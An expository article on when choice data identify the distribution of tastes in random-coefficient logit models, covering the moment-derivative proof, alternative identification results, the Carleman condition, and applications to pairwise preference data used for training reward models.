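# When choice data determine the distribution of tastes: identification of random-coefficient logit models and its use with preference data

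## The random-coefficient logit model and what identification means

A random-coefficient logit model, or mixed logit, describes how people in a population choose among a few options. The options have measurable features, such as the price and fuel consumption of a car or the length of a chatbot's answer, and each person weighs those features by their own coefficients. The researcher can't observe the coefficients directly, but tries to infer their distribution in the population from the options people faced and the choices they made. This distribution describes people's tastes, such as how many like or dislike long answers, and how strongly.

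Whether choices carry enough information for that is a question of identification, and economists used the model for almost thirty years before they had an answer. Train (2012), in his textbook chapter *Mixed Logit*, traces the first applications to two 1980 studies of car demand, by Boyd and Mellman and by Cardell and Dunbar. Both used market shares, so they had to average over tastes only once for the whole market. Data on individual customers require that average for every customer, which became practical only with faster computers and better simulation methods. The model is now a standard tool in transport research, marketing and the study of industries. The same mathematics is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers of language models ask large numbers of people which of two answers they prefer.

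### From utility to choice probabilities

The logit model begins with one person and a menu of options. Write ψⱼ for the list of features of option j and β for the person's list of coefficients. The utility of option j to this person is

uⱼ = β′ψⱼ + εⱼ

where β′ψⱼ is the weighted sum of the features (first coefficient times first feature, plus second times second, and so on) and εⱼ is random noise that stands for everything else that sways the choice. The person takes the option with the highest utility. In a logit model the noise terms are independent across options and follow the Type I extreme value distribution, under which the chance that εⱼ falls below a value t is exp(−exp(−t)). The attraction of this distribution is the short formula it gives for the probability of choosing j:

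P(j) = exp(β′ψⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β′ψₖ)

The sum runs over all options on the menu. Demand studies usually include an outside option, such as buying nothing, and set its utility to zero apart from noise, so that it adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. Utility has no natural unit or zero point, so the fixed spread of the noise sets the unit and the outside option sets the zero.

With two options the formula becomes simpler still. The person prefers option 1 when β′ψ₁ + ε₁ exceeds β′ψ₂ + ε₂, that is, when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than β′z, where z = ψ₁ − ψ₂ is the feature difference. Teaching notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, give the fact that completes the derivation: the difference of two independent extreme value terms follows the logistic distribution. Hence

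P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(β′z), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The person picks the first option 50% of the time when β′z is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. The same formula appears in the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which every option has a score r, now often called a reward, and the first option is chosen with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). The two-option logit is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in the features, r = β′ψ.

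### Preference data and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a language model to behave as people want, relies on two-option choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first train the model on good answers that people have written. Writing such answers is expensive, and judging between two answers is much easier, so the developers next have the model produce several responses to the same prompt and ask annotators which of two is better. They fit a reward model to these pairwise comparisons, which assigns a score to any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

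In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of preference data, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record holds the prompt, the two responses and this single choice.

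Developers use the language model itself to turn responses into features. It converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3), which can serve as ψ. If the reward is β′ψ, fitting the reward model means choosing the β that makes the recorded verdicts most probable, which is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences z. Anything the two responses share cancels out of z, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

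All this assumes a single β. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, describes the standard practice of pooling many annotators' preferences into one likelihood and fitting one scalar reward. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) objects that the annotators in real data sets are anonymous and differ widely in tastes, values and expertise. Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, has the same problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit reward difference but still does not specify whose preferences count.

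### Letting the coefficients vary

The random-coefficient model gives each person a separate β. The distribution of β across the population is the mixing distribution F, with density f where it has one. The share of the population that picks option j from a given menu is then an average of logit probabilities, weighted by how common each β is:

P(j) = ∫ [exp(β′ψⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β′ψₖ)] dF(β)

and for two options P = ∫ σ(β′z) dF(β). The same F appears for every menu, which is already an assumption, since it rules out that people with unusual tastes see unusual options.

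Two populations can have the same average coefficient but different distributions of tastes. In this invented example, length is the only feature. Everyone in population A has a coefficient of 1, so everyone mildly likes longer answers. In population B, 80% of people have a coefficient of 2 and 20% have −3, so the average is also 1. For each difference in length, the table gives the share of each population that prefers the longer of two answers, and the single coefficient we would estimate for B with a pooled Bradley–Terry model if every pair in the data had that difference.

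| Difference in length (z) | Population A | Population B | Pooled coefficient for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 71.4% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 78.6% | 0.65 |

The two populations look almost the same when differences are small, but they differ more when differences are large, because the majority in B is already close to unanimous and the minority keeps the total down. The last column illustrates Rawat's point that the score estimated from pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled the pairs. The estimate falls by a third between the rows even though nobody's tastes change.

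Suppose a developer knows the average exactly. Making every answer one unit longer raises average utility by 1 in either population. Everybody in A gains, but a fifth of the people in B lose 3 each, and these losses cannot be seen from the average. Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, make this point in general for welfare economics, where an analyst needs f itself to work out how gains and losses from a change are spread over a population.

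The same issue arises with personalised reward models. If B's users each receive the version they prefer, the average gain over giving everyone the shorter answer is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 1 when everyone gets the longer one. In A, personalisation gains nothing. The developer can use F to judge whether separate reward models are worth building, but needs some answers from a particular user to tell whether that user belongs to the minority. These sums also make the substantive assumption that a unit of utility counts the same for everyone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* treats comparing intensities between people as a separate problem that remains even with perfect knowledge of each annotator's preferences.

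### What identification means

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the many uses of "identification" in econometrics, starts by supposing that we have unlimited data of the type at hand, so there is no sampling error. An unknown quantity is identified if we would then know it for certain. For a choice model, unlimited data would give us exact choice probabilities for every menu the data cover. F is nonparametrically identified if only one mixing distribution fits those probabilities, out of a broad class that is not limited to a particular shape.

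Bajari and colleagues state this in terms of the map, given by the integral above, from each distribution F to a set of choice probabilities. F is identified if this map is one-to-one, meaning that any two different distributions F₀ and F₁ give different probabilities on at least one menu. The bottom row of the table shows that populations A and B meet this condition, but identification requires every other pair of distributions to meet it too.

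The phrase "of the type at hand" is needed because F may be identified from one kind of data and not from another, even when the people are the same. An annotator who answers once provides different information from one who answers ten times under the same identifier, and a choice among four responses provides different information from a choice between two.

Identification comes before estimation because, as Lewbel notes, without it no estimator can be consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth as the sample grows. But an identified distribution can still be hard to estimate. At z = 0.5 the gap between A and B is about a tenth of a percentage point, and it takes roughly 740,000 comparisons for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. Bajari and colleagues warn of the general problem that even when the map is one-to-one, tiny changes in the choice probabilities may correspond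 to large changes in F.

If two distributions imply the same choice probabilities, they fit every data set of that type equally well, including held-out test data. A reward model can therefore predict held-out comparisons very accurately even when its distribution of tastes is wrong.

Applied researchers have mostly avoided the problem by assuming a family for F, usually the normal, so that the data need to determine only a few numbers. A normal distribution with population B's correct mean of 1 and variance of 4 puts 31% of people below zero and 7% below −2, when the true share is 20% in both cases. It therefore overstates how many people dislike long answers and badly understates how much they dislike them. According to Bajari and colleagues, nobody knew before 2009 whether several distributions would fit the data equally well without the normality assumption.

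### Why a flexible model can leave F undetermined

A well-known theorem does not settle the question of identification, though it can seem to. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) proves that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can match the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Random utility models are a very broad class in which people maximise a utility that varies at random across the population. The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial with random coefficients in the attributes of the options and the characteristics of the person, then adds a little extreme value noise, which makes the model a mixed logit.

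This theorem shows that some mixed logit comes close to the truth, but several very different ones may come equally close. Identification requires uniqueness, and McFadden and Train said that their result leaves open whether the conditions for identification hold.

The theorem also depends on the freedom to add polynomial terms. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reserves "mixed logit" for models with unrestricted utility functions and uses "random coefficients logit" only when utility is linear in the given features. Most authors treat the names as synonyms, but the distinction is useful here because the linear version is much less flexible. For example, if three responses have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and length is the only feature, the medium response can never receive more than a third of the choices, whatever F is, because exp(β)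 + exp(3β) is always at least 2 exp(2β). The model therefore cannot represent a population that unanimously prefers the medium response. Adding squared length as a second feature removes this limit.

Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, turned this into an exact condition. For a fixed, finite set of options, random-coefficient models can approximate every random utility model across menus if and only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent, which in general requires the number of features to be at least the number of options minus one. In their data on DVD sales, with four products and two features, the linear model failed to approximate half of all possible preference rankings. They also describe a market where a quarter of the customers want one particular product and otherwise buy nothing. The fitted model may wrongly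 predict that these customers will switch to another product, leading the retailer to drop the one they want and lose them.

Chang and colleagues state that their question is approximation, not identification, and their condition can hold when the distribution of tastes is not identified. The three responses above satisfy the condition once squared length is included. But the menus formed from three responses yield only five independent choice probabilities, one for each pair and two for the full set, which are too few to determine a distribution of arbitrary shape.

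### The assumptions at stake

Bajari and colleagues proved that F is identified when people choose among three or more options whose features vary smoothly. Their argument does not carry over to two options without a further restriction, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, lists the failure of pairwise data among the known limits of the Bradley–Terry model. The positive result relies on five assumptions, and preference data put pressure on each of them:

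- Logistic noise: the noise terms are independent Type I extreme value draws, with the same spread for everyone.
- Linear index: features affect choices only through the weighted sum β′ψ, and the researcher has the right features.
- Feature support: the features vary continuously over some open set of values, which may be small but has to include zero.
- Moments: the averages of powers of the coefficients are finite and grow slowly enough to determine F.
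- Independence from features: people with different coefficients face the same distribution of options.

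## Three or more options with smoothly varying features: the Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari theorem

The proof uses the derivatives of choice shares at a single point. Suppose all options have features of zero, so only noise separates them, and we raise one feature of one option slightly. The slope of that option's share of choices gives the average coefficient in the population, the curvature gives the average squared coefficient, and each further derivative gives the average of the next power. These averages are the moments of F, and for a large class of distributions, the full list of moments determines F. Bajari and colleagues circulated the argument in a 2009 working paper, and a journal version with Fox as first author followed in 2012.

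### The assumptions of the 2009 working paper

The working paper treats a more general model than the logit. Take one option, write x for its list of features, and suppose that a person with coefficients β picks it with probability g(x′β), where g is a known function, the link. The share of the population that picks the option is

P(x) = ∫ g(x′β) f(β) dβ

We observe P, know g and want f. The 2009 version assumes that:

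- β is independent of x, so the same f applies at every x.
- The absolute moments mₗ = ∫ ‖β‖ˡ f(β) dβ, where ‖β‖ is the length of the vector β, are finite for every l ≥ 1 and satisfy the Carleman condition Σ mₗ^(−1/l) = ∞, which stops them from growing too fast.
- g has derivatives of every order near zero, and every derivative g⁽ˡ⁾(0) is finite and nonzero.
- x takes all values in some open set that contains x = 0.

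The assumption on g excludes some simple links. If the probability of choosing an option were linear in x′β, all derivatives after the first would be zero, and choices would identify only the average coefficients. A polynomial link of degree v identifies the moments only up to order v. An exponential link satisfies the assumption because it has the same nonzero derivative at every order.

### From derivatives to moments

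Take two features, so that x′β = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂, and differentiate P with respect to the first:

∂P/∂x₁ = ∫ g′(x₁β₁ + x₂β₂) β₁ f(β) dβ

The factor β₁ comes from the chain rule. At x = 0 the argument of g′ is zero for every person, whatever their coefficients, so g′(0) is a constant and moves outside the integral:

∂P/∂x₁ = g′(0) E[β₁] at x = 0

The whole proof depends on this step. Away from zero, people with different coefficients sit at different points of the curve g, and the slope of P mixes their coefficients with their positions. At zero they all sit at the same point. Since P is data and g′(0) is a known number, dividing one by the other gives the mean of β₁, and the derivative with respect to x₂ gives the mean of β₂ in the same way. Differentiating again gives, at x = 0,

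∂²P/∂x₁² = g″(0) E[β₁²]

∂²P/∂x₂² = g″(0) E[β₂²]

∂²P/∂x₁∂x₂ = g″(0) E[β₁β₂]

The variance of β₁ is E[β₁²] − E[β₁]², and the covariance of the two coefficients is E[β₁β₂] − E[β₁]E[β₂]. We now know how much people differ in each taste and whether the two tastes are correlated.

With any number of features the pattern continues. Each differentiation brings down one more coefficient, so for any choice of l features k₁, …, kₗ, with repeats allowed,

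∂ˡP/∂x(k₁)…∂x(kₗ) = g⁽ˡ⁾(0) E[β(k₁)···β(kₗ)] at x = 0

Dividing by g⁽ˡ⁾(0) gives every moment of order l. If another distribution f₁ with finite moments fits the same choice probabilities, it gives P the same derivatives at zero and so has the same moments as f. Because f satisfies the Carleman condition, its moments determine it uniquely, so f₁ and f are the same distribution.

We moved the derivative inside the integral, which Bajari and colleagues justify by the smoothness of g near zero. That justification is incomplete if coefficients are unbounded, because x′β can then be large for some people even when x is tiny. For the logit link, the exchange is valid because each derivative of g is bounded everywhere. The lth derivative of the integrand is therefore never larger than a constant times ‖β‖ˡ, which has a finite average by the moment assumption. With an exponential link, we would also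 have to assume that the average of exp(x′β) is finite for x near zero.

### Why no derivative of the logit link vanishes

To apply the general result we have to check that the logit link has no zero derivative at zero. Let there be J inside options, meaning the options other than the outside option, and hold the features of all but one of them at zero. Each of these J − 1 options then adds 1 to the denominator of the logit formula, just as the outside option does. Writing a for x′β, the remaining option has choice probability

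g(a) = eᵃ / (J + eᵃ)

Repeated use of the quotient rule shows that the pth derivative always has the form

[c(p,1) Jᵖ eᵃ + c(p,2) Jᵖ⁻¹ e²ᵃ + … + c(p,p) J eᵖᵃ] / (J + eᵃ)ᵖ⁺¹

where the c's are whole numbers. Differentiating once more turns each set of coefficients into the next:

c(p+1, j) = j · c(p, j) − (p + 2 − j) · c(p, j−1)

The recursion starts from c(1,1) = 1, and any c with j below 1 or above p counts as zero. The coefficients are 1 for the first derivative; 1 and −1 for the second; 1, −4 and 1 for the third; and 1, −11, 11 and −1 for the fourth. Each step multiplies the first coefficient by 1 and the last by −1, so the first is always 1 and the last alternates between 1 and −1.

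Setting a = 0 and taking out a factor J leaves

g⁽ᵖ⁾(0) = J · (Jᵖ⁻¹ + … ± 1) / (J + 1)ᵖ⁺¹

This can be zero only if the polynomial in brackets is zero. Suppose it is, for some positive whole number J. Every term except the last contains J as a factor, so J must also divide the last term, which is 1 or −1. J must then be 1, so no derivative of any order is zero when J is 2 or more. This argument is the rational-root test. The 2009 version misprints the denominator as Jᵖ⁺¹, but this doesn't affect the proof, which depends only on the numerator.

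| Order | Derivative at zero | Value for J = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | J / (J+1)² | 2/9 |
| 2 | J(J − 1) / (J+1)³ | 2/27 |
| 3 | J(J² − 4J + 1) / (J+1)⁴ | −2/27 |
| 4 | J(J³ − 11J² + 11J − 1) / (J+1)⁵ | −10/81 |

The third row shows why it matters that J is a whole number. The roots of J² − 4J + 1 are 2 − √3 and 2 + √3, or about 0.27 and 3.73, so the polynomial isn't zero for any possible number of options in a menu.

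The extra option moves the starting point away from the logistic curve's point of symmetry. The link, g(a) = σ(a − ln J), is the logistic curve shifted right by ln J. With two inside options and an outside option, each starts with a third of the choices, where the curve bends. With J = 1, the starting share is a half. The theorem requires J ≥ 2 because the logistic curve is symmetric about that point, so all even derivatives vanish there.

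### Recovering the two groups

Recall the invented population B, in which 80% of people have a coefficient of 2 on length and 20% have −3. Let them choose among two responses and an outside option, and vary the length x of one response around zero while the other stays at zero. An analyst who knew the resulting curve P(x) exactly, and nothing else, would find derivatives at zero of 2/9, 10/27, −2/27 and −290/81. Dividing by the values in the table gives

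E[β] = 1, E[β²] = 5, E[β³] = 1, E[β⁴] = 29

In this case the first four moments determine the distribution. The average of (β² + β − 6)² is E[β⁴] + 2E[β³] − 11E[β²] − 12E[β] + 36 = 29 + 2 − 55 − 12 + 36 = 0. Because a square is never negative, its average can be zero only if β² + β − 6 is zero for practically everyone, which means their coefficients are 2 or −3. A mean of 1 then requires that 80% of the population have a coefficient of 2 and 20% have a coefficient of −3. This result doesn't depend on assuming in advance that there are two groups. Bajari and colleagues mention the general version of this test, in which a zero determinant of a matrix built from the moments (a Hankel matrix) means that finitely many moments determine the distribution. For a distribution spread over a continuum of coefficients, the determinant is not zero at any order, and the proof then needs the full infinite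 sequence of moments.

Suppose responses also differ in the number of sources they cite, and the majority has a coefficient of 1 on this second feature while the minority has a coefficient of 4. The average product of the two coefficients is 0.8 × 2 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) × 4 = −0.8, so the mixed derivative is −0.8 × 2/27, or about −0.06. If tastes for length and for sources were unrelated but each had the same distribution as before, the average product would be 1 × 1.6 = 1.6 and the mixed derivative about +0.12. Choices from menus that vary both features together therefore show that the people who dislike length care most about sources.

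The moments can also be used to check the model. With J = 2, g″(0) is positive and an average of squares can't be negative, so the share of the lengthened response can't curve downwards at zero. If the observed share does, no distribution of tastes fits it, and one of the other assumptions must be wrong.

The theorem proves that, with unlimited data, variation in features over a tiny range is enough to identify the distribution of tastes, but someone designing a study would want features to vary much more widely. Population B and the normal distribution with the same mean and variance give P the same first two derivatives. They first differ in the third moment, which is 1 for B and 13 for the normal. At x = 0.1 this changes the response's share by 0.017 percentage points, and about 32 million people would have to choose from that menu before the difference reached two standard errors. At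 x = 1 population B picks the response 63.4% of the time and the normal population 54.6%, a difference that a few hundred choices could detect.

### What the features have to do

An open set can be arbitrarily small, but it must extend in every direction, so each feature has to vary continuously and separately from the others. Squared length can't vary separately from length, so adding it as a second feature, the earlier remedy for an inflexible linear model, takes the model outside the theorem. If β₁ is the coefficient on length and β₂ the coefficient on its square, the second derivative of P with respect to length is g″(0) E[β₁²] + 2g′(0) E[β₂], which combines two unknown moments. We can separate them by varying the lengths of two responses at once, because the mixed derivative depends only on E[β₁²]. The 2009 paper offers no general guarantee for higher moments.

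The theorem also doesn't cover features that take only a few values, such as whether a response contains a refusal. Bajari and colleagues point out that their argument works separately at each value of such a feature, and that as of 2009 nobody had studied how to identify the distribution of the feature's coefficient in a discrete choice model.

The model also implies that at x = 0, everyone values each inside option as much as the outside option, apart from noise. It is hard to picture this being true of a car with a price of zero and no fuel consumption. Applied models usually add an intercept to each option's utility to represent appeal that the measured features don't capture.

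### What the 2012 article adds

The journal article contains two identification arguments, and Bajari and colleagues describe only one of them as constructive. A constructive proof gives a way to compute the unknown distribution, as the derivatives do here for its moments, while a non-constructive proof shows only that no other distribution can fit. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, report that the non-constructive results use alternative assumptions but still require a known noise distribution.

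Allen and Rehbeck also credit the 2012 article with extending the derivative argument to intercepts that are the same for everyone. The argument then works for all intercept values outside a set of measure zero, which we can see from the formula above. With intercepts, the link becomes g(a) = eᵃ / (C + eᵃ), where C is the combined weight of the other options relative to this one, and the shares at x = 0 reveal C. The polynomials are the same as before with C in place of J, but C can be any positive number, including a root. If C = 1, the option starts with half of all choices and its second derivative vanishes. If C = 2 + √3, it starts with about 21% and its third derivative vanishes. Each polynomial has finitely many roots, so the exceptional values of C are countable, and a value drawn from a continuous range hits one with probability zero. But a C close to a root still makes estimation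 difficult, because we would have to divide by a number close to zero.

According to Allen and Rehbeck, the 2012 article notes that when features do not vary around zero, one can subtract a central value c, such as the mean, and apply the argument to the deviations. Because x′β = c′β + (x − c)′β, this requires c′β to be the same for everyone, which means assuming that differences in taste have no effect at x = c.

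Kim (2014), in *Identification of the Distribution of Random Coefficients*, extended the approach to nested logit and probit models and to dynamic models, in which people take later choices into account. The key condition is that each type of person's choice probability belongs to a class that includes the analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Allen and Rehbeck add that Kim's nested logit result covers only the case of zero intercepts.

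### Giving up the logistic noise

The derivative argument divides by constants that come from the logistic noise. If the noise has another distribution, the constants are wrong, and the moments are generally wrong too. Several economists have therefore looked for proofs that don't assume a particular noise distribution, and most of these proofs instead require much more variation in the features.

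*A Note on Nonparametric Identification of Distributions of Random Coefficients* (Fox, 2017) has the version of the method that is easiest to follow. Suppose each option has a price and everyone prefers to pay less. We measure utility in money, so that the coefficient on price is −1 for everyone, and call the rest of an option's utility, including its noise, the person's value for it. A person buys nothing if every option costs more than they value it, so the share of people who buy nothing at given prices is the share whose value for each option is below its price. Varying the prices over all possible combinations therefore traces out the joint distribution of values, without any assumption about its shape.

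Fox then repeats this at different levels of the other features, which need to vary only over an open set. Each option's value is linear in these features, with random coefficients and a random intercept, so Fox can use a theorem by Masten on systems of regression equations to recover the joint distribution of coefficients and noise. The theorem requires this distribution to have finite moments and to be uniquely determined by them, so the result still depends on a moment condition even though it no longer assumes logistic noise.

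Unlike the 2009 theorem, the method also identifies the noise and lets it be correlated with tastes. But it requires prices over the whole real line. If 1% of people would pay more than 500 for an option, we can learn how much more only from prices above 500. Fox concedes that the condition is "not particularly attractive" but uses the case of a single option to show that some version of it is unavoidable when the noise is unrestricted, because the share of people who decline at a price of p equals the distribution function of values at p. The logit model instead uses the assumed shape of the noise to extrapolate beyond the observed range.

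The price also has to affect everyone in the same direction. Beyond this, measuring utility in money adds no assumption here, because Fox leaves the joint distribution of coefficients and noise unrestricted. In the logit model it would change the assumptions, because dividing by each person's price coefficient would give the noise a different spread for different people. Preference data have no obvious counterpart to a price. Length can't fill that role, because a fifth of population B dislikes it and answers do not come in unlimited lengths.

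Fox and Gandhi (2009), in *Identifying Heterogeneity in Economic Choice Models*, had earlier identified the distribution of entire utility functions, which need not be linear in the features. They prove that identification follows from a condition on how agents in the model choose, which they call separability. Bajari and colleagues note that this result also needs a feature with a coefficient of known sign and, for full identification, unlimited range. Fox and Gandhi also assume that the population consists of finitely many types, although the analyst need not know how many there are or what their preferences are. This assumption holds for population B but not for a normal distribution. The Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari theorem covers both if we read f as a distribution that may have point masses, since the moment argument also works for such distributions.

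*Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice Demand Models with Heterogeneous Consumers* (Berry and Haile, 2009) mainly addresses a problem that Bajari and colleagues leave aside. Sellers tend to charge more for products with attractive qualities that the researcher can't see, so price is not independent of these unseen influences on demand. Berry and Haile account for this with instruments, which are variables that shift price but are unrelated to the hidden qualities. For the wide variation, they use measures that differ between consumers facing the same products, such as the distance from each person's home to each hospital.

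They identify the joint distribution of the options' utilities, given the options' features, not the distribution of coefficients. Bajari and colleagues object that this is not enough to answer some questions about welfare. Suppose that on each of two menus half the people get a utility of 1 and the other half get 0. Moving from one menu to the other might change nobody's utility, or half the people might gain 1 while the other half lose 1. Each menu has the same distribution of utilities in both cases, so only a model that follows each person's tastes across menus can distinguish them. The distribution of utilities is enough for predicting demand, though. Berry and Haile show that the demand system remains identified under a condition weaker than unlimited range, and they argue that many applications need only the demand system.

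Like the 2009 theorem, Allen and Rehbeck's result needs only a small range of feature values, but it does so without specifying the noise distribution. They assume that the noise is independent of the coefficients and average over it first. Let V(u₁, u₂, …) be the average utility a person gets from their best option when the options are worth u₁, u₂ and so on before noise. By the envelope theorem, the derivative of V with respect to uₖ is the probability of choosing option k. In the logit model, V is known, and the derivatives at zero give the moments as before. Allen and Rehbeck treat V as unknown and use the fact that its mixed derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation.

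Take two options, each with one feature of its own, and let β₁ and β₂ be the coefficients on these features. Raising the first option's feature changes the second option's share at the rate V₁₂ E[β₁], where the subscripts on V mark derivatives. Raising the second option's feature changes the first option's share at the rate V₂₁ E[β₂]. Since V₁₂ = V₂₁, the ratio of the two rates is E[β₁]/E[β₂], and the unknown V has dropped out. Writing S₁ and S₂ for the shares and ∂₁ and ∂₂ for derivatives with respect to the two features, the equations for the second moments are

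∂₁∂₁S₂ = V₁₁₂ E[β₁²]

∂₁∂₂S₁ = V₁₁₂ E[β₁β₂]

∂₁∂₂S₂ = V₁₂₂ E[β₁β₂]

∂₂∂₂S₁ = V₁₂₂ E[β₂²]

If we know E[β₁²], the first equation gives V₁₁₂, the second gives E[β₁β₂], the third gives V₁₂₂ and the fourth gives E[β₂²]. This fails if E[β₁β₂] is zero, so Allen and Rehbeck have to assume that enough moments are nonzero. They also need to know one moment at every order, so they fix all the moments of one coefficient. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that this coefficient is independent of all the others and fix only the size of its mean, which amounts to choosing a unit. For annotators, independence would mean, for example, that how much someone likes long answers is independent of their other tastes.

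The table compares the proofs' assumptions and conclusions. "Unlimited" means that one feature of every option can take any real value.

| Proof | Noise | Range of features | Main further restrictions | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajari and colleagues, 2009 | Logistic | Open set around zero | F determinate; at least two inside options | Distribution of coefficients |
| Fox | Unknown, may be correlated with tastes | Unlimited | One coefficient of common sign; joint distribution determinate | Joint distribution of coefficients and noise |
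| Fox and Gandhi | Unknown | Unlimited | One coefficient of known sign; finitely many types | Distribution of utility functions |
| Berry and Haile | Unknown | Unlimited, less for demand alone | One coefficient of known sign; instruments if price depends on hidden qualities | Distribution of utilities given features |
| Allen and Rehbeck | Unknown, independent of tastes | Open set around zero | Scale of one coefficient known; enough nonzero moments; separate features for each option | Moments of the coefficients, and F if determinate |

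## A log-normal coefficient: moments, the Carleman condition and what its failure means

The Carleman condition in the 2009 theorem rules out a distribution that applied researchers use all the time. Nobody prefers to pay more, so in a demand model the coefficient on a price cut should be positive for everyone, and a normal distribution always puts some people below zero. The usual remedy is to make the coefficient log-normal, which means that its logarithm is normal. If ln β has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is

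f(β) = exp(−(ln β)²/2) / (β√(2π)), for β > 0

Half the population has a coefficient below 1, and one person in a hundred has a coefficient above 10. All the moments are finite, with E[βᵏ] = exp(k²/2), but they grow very fast. The first four are about 1.6, 7.4, 90 and 2,981. The previous section showed that every moment can be recovered from choice data, but other distributions have exactly the same moments.

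### The moment problem

The moment problem asks whether a distribution with a given list of moments exists and whether it is the only one. The problem has three classical versions, depending on where the distribution may lie: a bounded interval (Hausdorff), the half-line from zero upwards (Stieltjes) and the whole line (Hamburger). On a bounded interval, at most one distribution has a given list of moments. The moments give the average of every polynomial in β, polynomials approximate any continuous function on the interval as closely as we like, and the averages of all continuous functions determine the distribution. On an unbounded range, a polynomial eventually moves far away from the function it approximates, and whether this matters depends on how much of the population has extreme values of β.

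Carleman's condition of 1926 is a limit on how much. On the whole line it is

Σₖ E[β²ᵏ]^(−1/(2k)) = ∞

and any distribution that satisfies it is determinate. The table works out the terms of this sum for five kinds of coefficient.

| Coefficient | E[β²ᵏ] | kth term of the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −M and M | at most M²ᵏ | at least 1/M | infinite |
| Standard normal | 1 · 3 · 5 ··· (2k − 1) | at least 1/√(2k) | infinite |
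| Laplace, density ½exp(−\|β\|) | (2k)! | at least 1/(2k) | infinite |
| Log-normal | exp(2k²) | exp(−k) | 0.58 |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | infinite once 2k ≥ ν | none | undefined |

The identification argument fails at an earlier stage for the Student-t distribution than for the log-normal. The Student-t density falls like a power of β, so only finitely many of its moments exist. With three degrees of freedom, the mean and variance are finite but the third absolute moment is not, so the derivative argument can recover no moments beyond the second.

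Lin (2017), in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, reports Klebanov and Mkrtchyan's bound on the distance between two distributions that share their first 2n moments. The bound shrinks to zero as the sum of the first n − 1 terms in the Carleman condition grows. This sum grows in proportion to n for a bounded coefficient, to √n for a normal one and only to ln n for a Laplace one. For a log-normal coefficient it never exceeds 0.58, so the bound does not shrink to zero.

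If we know that β is positive, a weaker condition is enough:

Σₖ E[βᵏ]^(−1/(2k)) = ∞

The log-normal fails this condition too, because the terms are exp(−k/4) and have a finite sum, 3.5. Some other heavy-tailed coefficients pass. *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) shows that densities proportional to exp(−β^α) on the half-line are determinate when α is at least ½ and indeterminate below that. On the whole line the dividing value is 1.

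### Several coefficients at once

Bajari and colleagues impose the Carleman condition on the length ‖β‖ of the whole coefficient vector. This suffices because the problem reduces to one dimension. The mixed moments of β determine the moments of any weighted sum c′β. Since |c′β| is at most ‖c‖‖β‖, the sum satisfies the one-dimensional condition, so its moments determine its distribution. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all such sums determine the joint distribution of β.

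No single coefficient exceeds ‖β‖ in absolute value, so the vector β satisfies Carleman's condition only if every marginal distribution does. One log-normal price coefficient among ten bounded ones is enough to make the condition fail. If every marginal has tails no heavier than the Laplace distribution's, the vector satisfies the condition however the coefficients depend on one another.

For a single positive coefficient, the version with lengths is stricter than necessary. Take the density ½exp(−√β), whose kth moment is (2k + 1)!. The half-line sum is infinite, but the terms of the sum in Bajari and colleagues' assumption fall like 1/k², so their sum is finite. The theorem as stated therefore excludes this coefficient, although its moments determine its distribution. *Ten Lectures* adds that a distribution determinate on the half-line is also determinate on the whole line if it has no mass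 at zero, so we don't have to assume that β is positive in the competing distributions.

### Other populations with the log-normal's moments

Failing Carleman's condition does not prove that a distribution is indeterminate, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary. For the log-normal, though, we can write down competitors. Consider the family

f(β) · [1 + ε sin(2π ln β)], with ε between −1 and 1

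The bracket is never negative, so these are densities if they integrate to one. To compare their moments with the log-normal's, we need the average of βᵏ sin(2π ln β) under f. Put t = ln β, which has a standard normal density, so that the average becomes

(1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(kt − t²/2) sin(2πt) dt

Completing the square turns kt − t²/2 into k²/2 − (t − k)²/2. Now substitute t = u + k:

(exp(k²/2)/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−u²/2) sin(2πu + 2πk) du

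For a whole number k, the shift by 2πk leaves the sine unchanged, so the integrand is an odd function multiplied by an even one and its integral is zero. Taking k = 0 shows that the densities integrate to one, and taking k = 1, 2, 3, … shows that every moment equals the log-normal's.

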